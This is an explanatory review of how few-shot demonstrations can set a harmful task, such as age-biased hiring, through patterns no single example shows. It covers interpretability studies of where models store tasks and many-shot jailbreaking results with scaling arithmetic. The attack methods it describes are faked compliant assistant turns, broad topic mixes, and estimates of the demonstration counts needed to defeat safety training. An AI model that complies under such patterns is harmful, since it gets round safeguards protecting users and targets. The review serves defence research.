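# Defending against harmful behaviour induced by distributed patterns in few-shot demonstrations

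## What does it mean for demonstrations to set a task together?

In in-context learning, a large language model picks up a task from worked examples in its prompt, with no change to the model. A model given a few English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English sentence will most likely reply in French without being told to translate. Developers use this constantly because examples are often easier to write than instructions. It also lets an attacker ask for something harmful without stating the request.

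Developers put safety filters in front of their models, and a simple filter checks the incoming text one example or one token at a time. Can such a filter catch a harmful task that the examples set only when taken together? If not, what should a defence check instead, and can any defence work without detecting the attack?

### Tokens, prompts and roles

A language model handles text as tokens, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) defines as atomic units such as words or pieces of words. For Anthropic's Claude models, one token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write.

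Training starts with next-token prediction, in which the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the most probable next token, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains. To write a reply, the model repeatedly predicts a token and adds it to the text. The context window limits how much text it can draw on. At the start of 2023, that was roughly 4,000 tokens, about the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some models had windows of a million tokens or more, according to Anthropic's blog post *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). This growth made it possible to fit hundreds of worked examples into one prompt.

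A model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens, even though the chat looks like an exchange between two parties. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a documentation page for a library that runs such models, states, "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens". Software turns the messages into that sequence and inserts special tokens that mark each message's role. The usual roles are system (standing directions for the model), user (the person asking) and assistant (the model's own replies).

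Models learn to treat these roles differently. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) explains that during safety training, text under the user label can contain rude words, typos or harmful requests, while text under the assistant label usually shows the model behaving as its developer wants. So a model has good reason to treat assistant text as a guide to how it should continue. But the model may not have written that text. OpenAI notes that developers using its API may send any sequence of messages, including assistant messages the model never wrote, so someone can invent both sides of a conversation and submit it as though it had happened. Worked examples can arrive in that form or all within a single user message, which Ackerman and Panickssery consider the normal arrangement when a user wants to teach a model something.

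### A task without an instruction

A prompt might contain three worked examples, "In: cat Out: CAT", "In: river Out: RIVER" and "In: lemon Out: LEMON", followed by "In: stone Out:". A competent model writes "STONE", even though nothing in the prompt mentions capital letters. Cheng and Zhang (2026) use this layout, and the word "cat", in *Single-Position Intervention Fails* to study prompts where the model has to infer the task from the examples alone.

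Each In–Out pair is a demonstration, or shot, which gives one input and the output the model is meant to imitate. The unanswered input at the end is the final question. The demonstrations also share a demonstration format: the two labels, a single word as output, and no full stop. The format can change without changing the task. For example, if somebody wanted the same capitals with a full stop after each word, the operation would be identical.

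Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "in-context learning" for this in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3. They contrasted it with fine-tuning, in which a developer changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training, by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, so removing the demonstrations from the prompt removes their effect. Brown and colleagues called a prompt zero-shot if it had no demonstrations, one-shot if it had one, and few-shot if it had several, which for them typically meant 10 to 100, as many as fitted into a window of 2,048 tokens. They left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or only recognises one it met in training. For capital letters it is surely recognition, but the answer is less obvious for an odd task that somebody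 has just made up.

Prompts have since grown to include many more demonstrations. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh et al., 2024) uses hundreds or thousands and finds that performance improves over the few-shot setting. There are therefore legitimate reasons to send a model a very long list of demonstrations.

In the capitals prompt, one demonstration, "Cat" followed by "CAT", is almost enough to show the task. Another task that Cheng and Zhang use requires more than one. One of its demonstrations pairs "5" with "10", which could mean doubling or adding five. Another pairs "7" with "14", which could mean doubling or adding seven. Of these rules, only doubling fits both pairs. A distributed pattern is a regularity of this sort, which exists only across several demonstrations and can't be read from any one of them alone.

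A distributed pattern can be harmful even when each demonstration looks harmless on its own. Suppose each demonstration pairs a short job application with one word, "interview" or "reject". Any single decision looks defensible, because employers often turn down reasonable candidates. But across forty demonstrations, every applicant over fifty is rejected, however well qualified, and equally qualified younger applicants get interviews. The final question is a new application from a 56-year-old. A model that continues the pattern discriminates by age, even though the prompt contains no instruction to do so.

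### Layers, activations and attention

The model has a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and its layers revise that vector one after another. The appendix to *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the vector as a shared channel that each component of the model takes input from and adds its output to. The vectors at each token and layer are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

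Information moves between tokens through attention, the operation at the centre of the transformer, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced and that today's language models build on. For the token at position i, attention computes a weighted sum

oᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ

where each v is a vector derived from one token's activations, and the weights a are positive and add up to one. The weight aᵢⱼ is large when a vector computed at position i matches a vector computed at position j, so the model can take a lot from a few relevant tokens and next to nothing from the rest. In a model that writes text from left to right, the sum stops at i. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the consequence: the output at a position depends only on the inputs up to and including that position.

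In the job prompt, the activations at the first "reject" are the same whether the next 39 decisions are fair or not, because later decisions cannot affect them. Evidence of the pattern can therefore build up only from one demonstration to the next. Only the last position in the prompt has access to all of it, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out in describing how such models work. Even with access to every demonstration, a model may still miss the pattern.

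### Three kinds of prompt, and the final question

In the best-known misuse of demonstrations, each one is openly harmful, so a person could see the problem by reading any one of them. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that fills a prompt with up to hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with requests that a safety-trained model would refuse, then adds the request the attacker wants answered. This is the original many-shot attack, a term for any prompt that uses dozens to hundreds of demonstrations to draw out behaviour the model was trained to refuse.

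In the job prompt, by contrast, each demonstration is harmless, but together they set a harmful task, so even a careful reading of each one on its own won't reveal the harm.

Earlier text is filler when its content hardly matters but its length could affect the model. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a useful range of material for telling these cases apart: harmful question-and-answer pairs, harmless pairs, an even mixture of the two, a single pair repeated hundreds of times, continuous prose, and meaningless placeholder text. Filler can be distinguished from a jointly set task by replacing the demonstrations with unrelated text of the same length. If the behaviour persists, the demonstrations were filler; if it disappears, they were setting a task.

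Harmless questions with helpful answers are hard to classify. They set a task, answering questions, but that task is harmless, so it makes sense to count them as filler when a harmful request follows. However, a long enough run of helpful answers might also set a pattern of never refusing. Only experiments can settle which description fits.

All of this concerns the text before the final question. Whether the final question is itself openly harmful is a separate variable. Kim and colleagues use 50 final questions chosen for being clearly harmful, after discarding any that models would answer without the long context. Anil and colleagues also have tests of that sort, but in one test, called "opportunities to insult", the final question is benign and the harm is that the model answers it with an insult, as the assistant in the demonstrations does. Considering the two variables together shows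 where in the prompt a defender could find a sign of harm.

| Earlier text | Final question openly harmful | Final question harmless on its face |
|---|---|---|
| Each demonstration openly harmful | In every demonstration and in the final question | In every demonstration |
| Each demonstration harmless, harmful task jointly set | In the final question and in the pattern across demonstrations | Only in the pattern across demonstrations |
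| Filler | Only in the final question | Nowhere: this is an ordinary long prompt |

The job prompt belongs in the middle row on the right, the only cell where a defender must rely on the combination alone. In the column to its left, a filter could in principle ignore the demonstrations and check only the last request. An attack in that column can therefore work very well, and use hundreds of demonstrations, without providing evidence that distributed patterns get past filters.

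### How much of the prompt a defence takes in

A token-level filter scores single tokens or short strings. The crudest version is a list of forbidden words. An example-level filter scores each demonstration as a whole, so it can flag an answer that explains something dangerous even if no single word in it is suspicious. But it scores each demonstration separately, so for the forty job decisions it gives forty scores, none of which depends on any other decision. Adding up the scores brings in a little of the context, but only what the separate scores already captured.

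A context-level detector scores the whole prompt or conversation at once, so it is the only one of these that can compare demonstrations with each other. This makes it possible to find a distributed pattern but doesn't guarantee it, since a detector trained on openly harmful conversations may have learned only to detect openly harmful sentences in a longer text.

A detector's scope depends on how much text can influence its score, not on how many token positions it takes input from. Some detectors use a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's activations instead of the text. A probe that uses activations only from the last token of the prompt still works at the level of the context, because attention gives those activations access to everything before that token.

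### Two ways of being wrong

A defence can fail by letting attacks through or by blocking innocent users. The usual measure of the first failure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a judge, normally another model, rates as having produced the harmful answer. Anil and colleagues use a classifier that recognises refusals, and Kim and colleagues compared several candidates before choosing GPT-4o, which was right more than 96% of the time. Even a judge that accurate can distort low rates. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time and the judge wrongly labels 4% of the harmless answers as harmful, the measured rate will be about 5%. Partly to deal with such low rates, Anil and colleagues also record the probability that the attacked model assigns to a given harmful answer, which can shift well before any harmful answer appears in a sample.

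Distributed patterns also make harmful replies harder to judge. If a model replies "reject" to the 56-year-old's application, a judge who sees only that application and reply has no grounds to call the reply harmful. The judge needs the demonstrations, the model's decisions on many applicants, or an explanation of the task. Otherwise the judge will miss harmful replies for the same reason that an example-level filter flags nothing, and the measured attack success rate will be too low.

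The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags. An attack success rate means little without it, since a filter that blocks every prompt stops every attack. Even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. If a service receives a million harmless prompts and a hundred attacks in a day, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% flags 10,000 of the harmless prompts. Even if it catches all hundred attacks, about 99% of its alarms are false.

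A detector's false positive rate also depends heavily on which harmless inputs are used to measure it. Ackerman and Panickssery test a related problem, whether a model with extra safety training refuses too much, on 200 benign requests that look toxic, which is a harder test than small talk. For a detector of harmful demonstrations, the hard cases are long, repetitive prompts full of harmless demonstrations, like those Agarwal and colleagues use for ordinary tasks. A false positive rate measured on short chat questions is a poor guide to how often the detector would wrongly flag these prompts.

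## Where does a model store a task it has learned from demonstrations?

When a model answers the capitals prompt with "STONE", its activations must already hold something that amounts to "write the word in capitals", because the prompt never states this instruction. If that information is stored at one token, a detector could look for it there, and a defence could perhaps overwrite it. Both would be harder if the information were spread across all the demonstrations.

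Researchers mostly study this question with activation interventions. They run the model, replace or alter some of its activations partway through, and check whether the answer changes.

### One vector for a whole task

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that in-context learning has two steps. The model first turns the demonstrations S into a single vector θ(S), which they called a task vector. It then applies that vector to the final question x without going back to the demonstrations:

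answer = f(x; θ(S))

This isn't obvious, since attention gives the last tokens access to the demonstrations at every layer. To test it, they used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". They ran the model on the demonstrations plus a dummy question and copied the vector of activations at the last arrow from a middle layer. Because the question was a dummy, the vector couldn't contain the real answer. Then they gave the model the real question and an arrow, with no demonstrations, and pasted the vector in at that arrow. Across 18 simple tasks and models of up to 30 billion parameters, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with demonstrations. With neither the demonstrations nor the vector, accuracy was 10–20%.

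They also found that a single vector, inserted in the right place, can override demonstrations of a different task. When the demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the demonstrations gave the next letter of the alphabet and the vector was for capitals, the model gave the capital 77% of the time.

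Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced where such a vector comes from. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention operations side by side, called heads. Todd and colleagues scrambled the outputs in a prompt so that the demonstrations no longer showed any task. They then ran the model on the scrambled prompt while replacing one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. The head's effect is the gain in the probability of the right answer:

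effect = P(right answer, head replaced) − P(right answer, head left alone)

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a task's function vector is the sum of the average outputs, on that task, of the ten attention heads with the largest average effect. On questions that the model got right with ten demonstrations, adding the function vector at the last token of a prompt without demonstrations raised average accuracy across six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The vectors also worked, though less well, in 20 prompt layouts other than the one they came from. The ten GPT-J heads attended mainly to the demonstrations' outputs rather than their inputs.

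These results don't show whether the vector contains the operation itself or something simpler, such as the kind of answer to give. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) gave a reason to suspect the second. It found that replacing the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones barely hurt performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. Performance depended instead on the set of possible labels, the kind of text in the inputs and the overall format.

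That doesn't hold for every task. If it did, the job prompt would be harmless, because its age discrimination lies entirely in which applicants get which label. A model that ignored the pairing would learn only to write "interview" or "reject". On the six tasks that Todd and colleagues used, which include naming capital cities and translating into French, scrambling the outputs cut GPT-J's accuracy to 39% on questions it had answered correctly with intact demonstrations. A model can often do a familiar classification task whatever the labels show, but it may fail when the pairing is the only clue to the task.

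### Swapping one task for another

Cheng and Zhang investigated which positions in the demonstrations carry the task. They used prompts with five demonstrations each, covering eight toy tasks: capitalising a word, giving its first letter, repeating it, counting its letters, doubling a number, labelling a word positive or negative, giving its opposite, and continuing an alternating sequence of letters. The main model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers and scored 96–100% on these tasks.

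The first probe was a simple one that averaged the activations at one position for each task, then assigned each new prompt to the task with the nearest average. At the last token of the last demonstration, it identified the right task 100% of the time from layer 4 onwards. At the first token of the final question, accuracy started at 12.5%, which is chance for eight tasks, and peaked at 83% at layer 12.

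For the swap, they averaged a position's activations over ten prompts for a source task and wrote the average over the same position in a prompt for a different, target task. The task counted as transferred if the model then answered the final question according to the source task. At the last demonstration token, where the probe was perfect, the task transferred 0% of the time at all 28 layers. Transfer was also 0% at the first token of the final question. Setting the last demonstration token's activations to zero at layer 14 left the model's accuracy at 100%.

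Swapping many positions at once gave a very different result. The table shows results for a source task of capitalising and a target task of repeating, where a successful swap made the model write "CAT" instead of "cat cat".

| Activations replaced | Answers that followed the source task |
|---|---|
| The last demonstration only | 0% |
| All demonstration inputs | 0% |
| All demonstration outputs | 94% |
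| All demonstration tokens | 96% |

The swap's success also depended on the layer. It worked 15% of the time at layer 4, 96% at layer 8, 30% at layer 12 and 10% at layer 16. Cheng and Zhang take this to mean that by layer 16 the later tokens have already received the relevant information from the demonstrations, so changing the demonstrations has little effect. In three other models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, the swap also worked best about 30% of the way through the layers, with success rates between 40% and 90%.

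The 96% figure comes from a single, favourable pair of tasks. The eight tasks form 56 ordered pairs. Cheng and Zhang report a mean transfer rate of 16.7%, but the full results in their appendix average about 12%. In those results, the rate is 50% or more for seven pairs and zero for 43.

Some of those zeros seem to result from the test's design. The final question still belongs to the target task, so after "double the number" is swapped into a prompt about words, the model has to double "cat", which has no obvious right answer. Some successes look easy for a similar reason. Capitalising transferred into the doubling prompts 100% of the time, but the capital form of "7" is "7", so the model only had to copy its input. The average is therefore a poor guide to how often a swap works when both tasks make sense for the same question.

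### Does every position matter, or none of them?

Cheng and Zhang then replaced random subsets of a prompt's roughly 19 output tokens. On average across three of the pairs that transferred well, replacing up to seven tokens changed the task at most 1% of the time. Replacing ten changed it 10% of the time, and replacing all of them changed it 90% of the time. Replacing every other token changed it 2% of the time.

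They conclude that "each output position contributes necessary information", but they also call the encoding fault-tolerant, because strong random noise at a single demonstration token did not lower accuracy at any layer. These claims can't both be literally true, since noise at a necessary position would lower accuracy.

The results are more consistent with each other than their descriptions suggest. If every demonstration's outputs carry enough information to keep the task going, damaging one of them has no effect because the others remain. But changing the task requires overwriting nearly all of them, because any that remain still indicate the old task. This redundancy would explain the sharp threshold without requiring any single position to be necessary.

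Another of their tests supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Source prompts with one, two or three demonstrations produced no transfer, while those with five produced 93%. Cheng and Zhang take this as proof that the task needs a critical mass of demonstrations. A simpler explanation is that three demonstrations supply activations for only three of the target's five, so the other two still show the old task. However, neither explanation fits another result. With five source demonstrations, transfer averaged 33% when the target prompt had five and 32% when it had eight, even though the source had no activations to replace those of the last three.

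Noise at the first token of the final question did much more damage, lowering accuracy by 53–100% in layers 0 to 14. Cheng and Zhang count this position as necessary for the task. But that token is part of the word the model has to capitalise or repeat, and a model that can't identify the word will fail however well it has learned the task.

### The operation or the shape of the answer?

To find out what the swapped activations contain, Cheng and Zhang kept the operation fixed and changed the format. Swapping activations from a "write in capitals" prompt into a "write in capitals with a full stop" prompt failed every time, as did swapping from letter counts in digits ("5") to letter counts in words ("five"). But swapping from "cat cat" to "cat, cat" worked 90% of the time. They conclude that the activations hold an output template, meaning the shape of the answer, and that a swap works only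 between compatible templates.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The two capitals tasks differ only in the full stop, so the swap could succeed only by removing it. If the replaced activations held the template, they should have removed it, as they did with the comma. Cheng and Zhang can say that the two templates were incompatible, but then they need a way to tell which templates are compatible before running the swap. Their best candidate is a matching number of output tokens. The main support for it is that "repeat the word" transferred 100% of the time into "repeat the word n times" when n was 2, and never when n was 3 or 4. But when n is 2, both tasks give the same answer, so a swap with no effect would also score 100%. They also found in a separate check that matching token counts didn't explain which pairs transferred.

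Swapping a task with the labels "positive" and "negative" into one with "good" and "bad" worked 100% of the time, and the reverse worked 95% of the time. Cheng and Zhang interpret this as evidence of an abstract template, separate from the particular words. But their definition of transfer requires the model to switch to the source task's labels, so the swap must have carried over the particular words.

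Small changes in format can still decide whether a swap works, which fits the finding in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that format accounts for much of the benefit of demonstrations. The experiments don't show that the operation is absent from the activations.

### The token just before the answer

Hendel and colleagues changed which task a model performed by using one vector at one position, even when the prompt contained demonstrations of a different task. Cheng and Zhang found that swaps at a single position had no effect. They suggest that function vectors succeed because averaging over many prompts captures the distributed information. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because Cheng and Zhang's single-position swaps failed despite averaging over ten prompts, while Hendel and colleagues succeeded with task vectors that each came from a single prompt.

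The choice of position is a better explanation. Cheng and Zhang tried single swaps at the last demonstration token, the separator and the first token of the final question, but not at the last token before the answer, where both Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues made their changes. Model size doesn't seem to be the reason either. In *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested task vectors on a Llama 3.2 model of the same size, and one vector raised accuracy at capitalising strings of letters from 0% to 87%. So the title of Cheng and Zhang's paper, *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, is broader than their tests support.

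Li, Campbell and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had already compared the positions directly in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and repeated the main tests on Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion. Their prompts marked each input with "Q:" and each output with "A:". At each of these format tokens, they tested whether a linear probe could tell which of 14 simple tasks the prompt showed, and whether the model would perform the task if they copied that token's activations to the same token in a prompt without demonstrations.

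The probes were almost perfect at every format token once the model had processed at least one full demonstration. For most tasks, however, copying a vector had almost no effect unless it came from the colon just before the answer. Copying from that colon worked well for 12 of the 14 tasks, and worked better when the vector came from a prompt with more demonstrations. Li and colleagues call these representations "just-in-time" because a usable version of the task forms when the model is about to answer, fades, and forms again at the next answer.

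Together, these results suggest that information about the task sits redundantly across the demonstrations' outputs in the early layers, and that attention gathers it at the last token in the middle layers, where it controls the answer. Overwriting nearly all the demonstrations early enough changes the task the model performs, as does overwriting the gathered information at the last token, but overwriting a single demonstration token does not.

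### When one position isn't enough

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that the single vector before the answer is limited because it acts like one blended demonstration, a weighted mix of all the real ones. In a simplified transformer, a single demonstration can only teach a mapping of the form W = abᵀ, which turns any input x into a multiple of the vector a. A task that works in both directions, such as switching the case of a letter ("a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b"), requires both Wx = y and Wy = x. Both x and y must then be multiples of a, so y = cx and x = cy for some number c. That gives c² = 1, which leaves only y = x or y = −x.

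A task vector should therefore work for copying, and perhaps for opposites, but not for case-switching. In a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on case-switching was 100% with ten demonstrations but 55% with the task vector, about what guessing between the two cases would give. The task vector reached 98% on copying and 73% on opposites. The proof uses a simpler transformer, but the real model failed where the proof predicts. Inserting vectors at every arrow of a prompt with a few demonstrations helped only slightly.

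Xiong and colleagues found a similar limit with other tasks. In the model where a task vector restored capitalising to 87%, it restored reversing a sequence to only 0.8% and removing duplicates to 2.3%, compared with 22% and 34% when the model had eight demonstrations. Their alternative starts from an exact identity for each attention head:

u = w·u′ + b

Here u is the head's output with the demonstrations present, and u′ is its output when it ignores them. The share of attention that goes to everything except the demonstrations is w, and b is what the head takes from the demonstrations. Average values of w and b were recorded at every layer, for tokens in both the final question and the answer, and replayed in prompts without demonstrations. Scores rose to 31% for reversing and 24% for removing duplicates. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, capitalising needed the replay only at the fixed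 format tokens. Reversing also relied on replay at the question's content tokens, and removing duplicates relied heavily on replay at the answer tokens as the model wrote them.

Li and colleagues found exceptions that look similar. Their vectors failed on two counting tasks, where vectors from prompts with 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of the accuracy the model had with the demonstrations themselves. When one answer had to combine several different tasks, the vector at the colon carried only the first. No single place stores every task, and the tasks stored across several places tend to be those that need more processing of the input.

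### How demonstrations add up

A distributed pattern needs something more than collection, because the model has to compare demonstrations with each other. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, looked at how a function vector builds up from the demonstrations in one prompt. They blocked attention so that the last token could draw on only one demonstration and the final question, which gave a separate vector vᵢ for each demonstration. The full vector turned out to be close to a weighted sum:

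v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

In Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, the sum accounted for at least 87.5% of the variation on average, and pasting it into a prompt without demonstrations recovered most of the full vector's effect. This result may explain why Cheng and Zhang's threshold is so sharp. Even if each replaced demonstration shifts the vector only a little, the answer could flip all at once when the new task outweighs the old one. The result also casts doubt on Cheng and Zhang's prediction that a function vector from a single demonstration should fail, although Wang and colleagues didn't test exactly that.

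A sum still allows demonstrations to be compared, because the weights and the individual vectors can depend on the other demonstrations. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which two out of three demonstrations were ambiguous, such as "cut" followed by "cut", which could show the past tense or plain copying. In one such task, the heads that build the function vector gave 32% of their attention to the clear demonstrations when the demonstrations couldn't draw on each other, and 61% when they could. So models use earlier demonstrations to identify which later ones are informative.

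Every one of those prompts still contained a few demonstrations that revealed the task on their own, whereas the job prompt contains none. Of Cheng and Zhang's tasks, doubling is the closest to the job prompt, since one pair of numbers isn't enough to determine the rule. Doubling never transferred to any other task, but simply because the other tasks' questions aren't numbers. These experiments therefore don't show how a model stores a pattern that no single demonstration reveals.

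### Reading a task and changing it

Editing the activations at one position may not change the task, even if a probe can read the task there. For example, a probe at the last demonstration token can identify the task every time, while rewriting the activations there has no effect on which task the model performs.

Information in a model's activations is *readable* if a probe can recover it, and *causally effective* if changing it changes what the model does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, gives two reasons why readable information may not be causally effective. The probe may pick up something that only correlates with the property of interest, and later layers may never use what the probe finds.

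The first reason applies to Cheng and Zhang's perfect score. The last demonstration token belongs to an output, so it might be part of a word in capitals, a digit, or the word "positive". A probe can largely tell the tasks apart by telling such tokens apart, and theirs was already 75% accurate at layer 0. This wouldn't work in the job prompt, because "reject" is the same word whether or not the pattern is discriminatory. Li and colleagues' probes are better evidence, since "Q", "A" and the colons are identical in every task, and accuracy stayed high even among tasks that share a vocabulary.

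The same gap appears outside in-context learning. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe that detects whether a statement is true into many smaller features of the activations. The features that best matched the probe's direction were often not the ones that drove the model's answers. Selecting features partly by their activation strength flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as selecting them by match alone.

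Information in a model's activations can also affect its behaviour without being easy to read. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested function vectors on 12 tasks in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nadaf converted the activations at each layer into scores for the next token, as the model itself does after its last layer, and checked whether the right answer ranked near the top. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, a function vector changed the behaviour although this method found the right answer at no layer. The reverse happened in only three. A more flexible probe recovered the information in five of the ten, but every method of reading it failed in the other five. These results don't contradict the near-perfect probes of Li and colleagues, because Nadaf was looking for the answer to the question rather than the name of the task. They do mean that failing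 to read information from the activations is weak evidence that it is absent.

A probe can detect harmful tasks using any signal that reliably accompanies them, even if that signal doesn't affect the model's behaviour. A defence that tries to remove the task has to change activations the model uses to perform it, and these may not be where a probe scores best.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to attacks. All the tasks in these in-context learning experiments were harmless, and Cheng and Zhang's models had at most about 3 billion parameters. Models are also trained to refuse harmful tasks, but not tasks involving capital letters, so demonstrations of a harmful task have to outweigh that training as well as identify the task.

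## Why do more demonstrations make a harmful answer more likely?

A safety-trained model will usually refuse a harmful request after a handful of harmful demonstrations, but it may comply after a few hundred. Anil and colleagues, in the study that established this effect, worked mostly with Claude 2.0, a 2023 Anthropic model, and put up to 256 demonstrations in a prompt. The table shows how often Claude 2.0 gave a harmful answer in their main test, which used requests that break AI companies' usage policies.

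| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful content | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

Up to eight demonstrations had practically no effect. The rates were still climbing in the longest prompts, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens.

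Other behaviours took fewer demonstrations. In the test with harmless final questions, Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about eight demonstrations and more than 90% of the time after 256. A third test used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy. With more than 128 demonstrations, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B all gave the psychopathic answer nearly 100% of the time.

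Anil and colleagues summarize their results by saying that the attack doesn't work at all with 5 demonstrations and works consistently with 256. The claim about 5 demonstrations fits the requests in the table better than the insults, while the claim about 256 fits the insults better.

Some members of the team repeated the experiment with separate code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0. The best attack that HarmBench's creators had tried on that model succeeded on 2%.

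### What the model picks up

The range of topics in the demonstrations made a large difference. When the final question asked for help with deception, demonstrations only about discrimination failed, but a mix from every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations of deception itself. For other categories, leaving out the target topic weakened the attack, but it still succeeded more often as the number of demonstrations increased.

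This suggests that the model learns something broader than how to answer one sort of question. A run of answers about discrimination fits an assistant that has no objection to that one topic, while a run of answers about fraud, weapons and harassment fits an assistant that never refuses. No single demonstration can show that breadth. So even in this attack, where each demonstration is openly harmful, part of what the model learns is a distributed pattern. (Whether the demonstrations have to be harmful at all is a separate question, and the next section takes it up.)

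The labels around the demonstrations mattered less. Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". The attack still worked, if anything better, possibly because safety training had used only the standard labels. When they used unrelated words as labels, the model learned from the conversation which word marked which speaker, and within the first few exchanges its activations at those words came to resemble its activations at the standard labels.

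### The power law

Besides success rates, Anil and colleagues tracked the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of particular harmful answers, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer. An answer that is certain has an NLL of 0, an answer with a probability of one half has an NLL of 0.69, and an answer with a probability of one in a thousand has an NLL of 6.9. A lower NLL therefore means a more effective attack. Averaged over many questions, the NLL after n demonstrations followed a power law:

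NLL = C n^(−α) + K

C sets the height of the curve, and α sets how quickly the NLL falls as n grows. K is the floor that the NLL approaches as the attacker adds demonstrations. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The line's downward slope is α and its intercept depends on C, so Anil and colleagues call α the slope and C the intercept.

In an invented case with C = 8, α = 0.4 and K = 0, the NLL is 8 after one demonstration, so the probability of a harmful answer is about 0.03%. The probability rises to about 3% after 8 demonstrations, 14% after 32 and 42% after 256.

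If extra safety training doubles C to 16, the attacker has to double n^0.4 to get back to 42%. This means multiplying n by 2^(1/0.4), or about 5.7, which raises the number of demonstrations from 256 to roughly 1,450. At about 340 tokens each, the average length in the main test, these would take up half a million tokens, which fits into a window of a million. Halving α instead would be a far better defence, because the attacker would have to square the number of demonstrations, from 256 to 65,536.

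This is why Anil and colleagues judge a defence mainly by whether it flattens the slope, which the fine-tuning they tried did not do.

The law describes the probability of one answer with one exact wording. Any exact wording of a long answer is improbable, so a figure like 42% is realistic only for an answer as short as "yes". The law is most useful for comparing prompts or models, and it doesn't directly predict the rates in the table above.

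Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper slopes and needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability. This is worrying because larger models also tend to be more capable of doing harm. The link between size and slope may not hold everywhere. On two ordinary benchmarks, a formula in which model size affects only the floor, not the slope, fitted an older family of models well. That formula failed on the psychopathy questions.

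### The same law for harmless tasks

Results on six datasets unrelated to safety, including trivia and common-sense questions, also followed power laws. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that the attack works through ordinary in-context learning. If so, a developer who removes the weakness may also remove the model's ability to learn from examples.

They also worked out how a power law could arise in a much simplified model. Suppose the model gathers each demonstration's information at its last token, and a single attention head then averages over all the demonstrations. This is close to the weighted sum that Wang and colleagues later found in real models. Each demonstration contributes a typical value plus some noise, and the noise in the average shrinks as n grows. To a good approximation, the expected success rate is then

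success = limit + c/n

where c is a constant, negative if more demonstrations help. This is a power law with an exponent of exactly 1. It shows that nothing exotic is needed to produce such a curve, but Anil and colleagues did not test whether real models work this way.

Ackerman and Panickssery reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller open model. However, *PANDAS* (2025) reports that success rates on models of about this size don't consistently rise with more demonstrations, and suggests that small models may make poorer use of very long prompts.

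### Each demonstration as evidence

The power law describes the curve but doesn't explain why a hundredth demonstration should still matter after the first 99. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a curve from an explanation. It treats the model as if it held several hypotheses about which task the prompt shows and updated the probability of each by Bayes' rule after every demonstration.

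With two hypotheses, such as "this assistant complies with harmful requests" and "this assistant refuses them", the rule is simple. Call the probability of a typical demonstration a under the first hypothesis and b under the second. Then

odds after n demonstrations = prior odds × (a/b)^n

The prior odds are the odds of the unwanted behaviour before any demonstration, and safety training should make them very low. Suppose they are a million to one against, and each demonstration doubles the odds in favour. After one demonstration, the odds are still 500,000 to one against. After ten, the unwanted behaviour has a probability of about 0.1%. Twenty demonstrations multiply the prior odds by 2^20, which is 1,048,576, and bring the probability to about 51%. Five more bring it to 97%.

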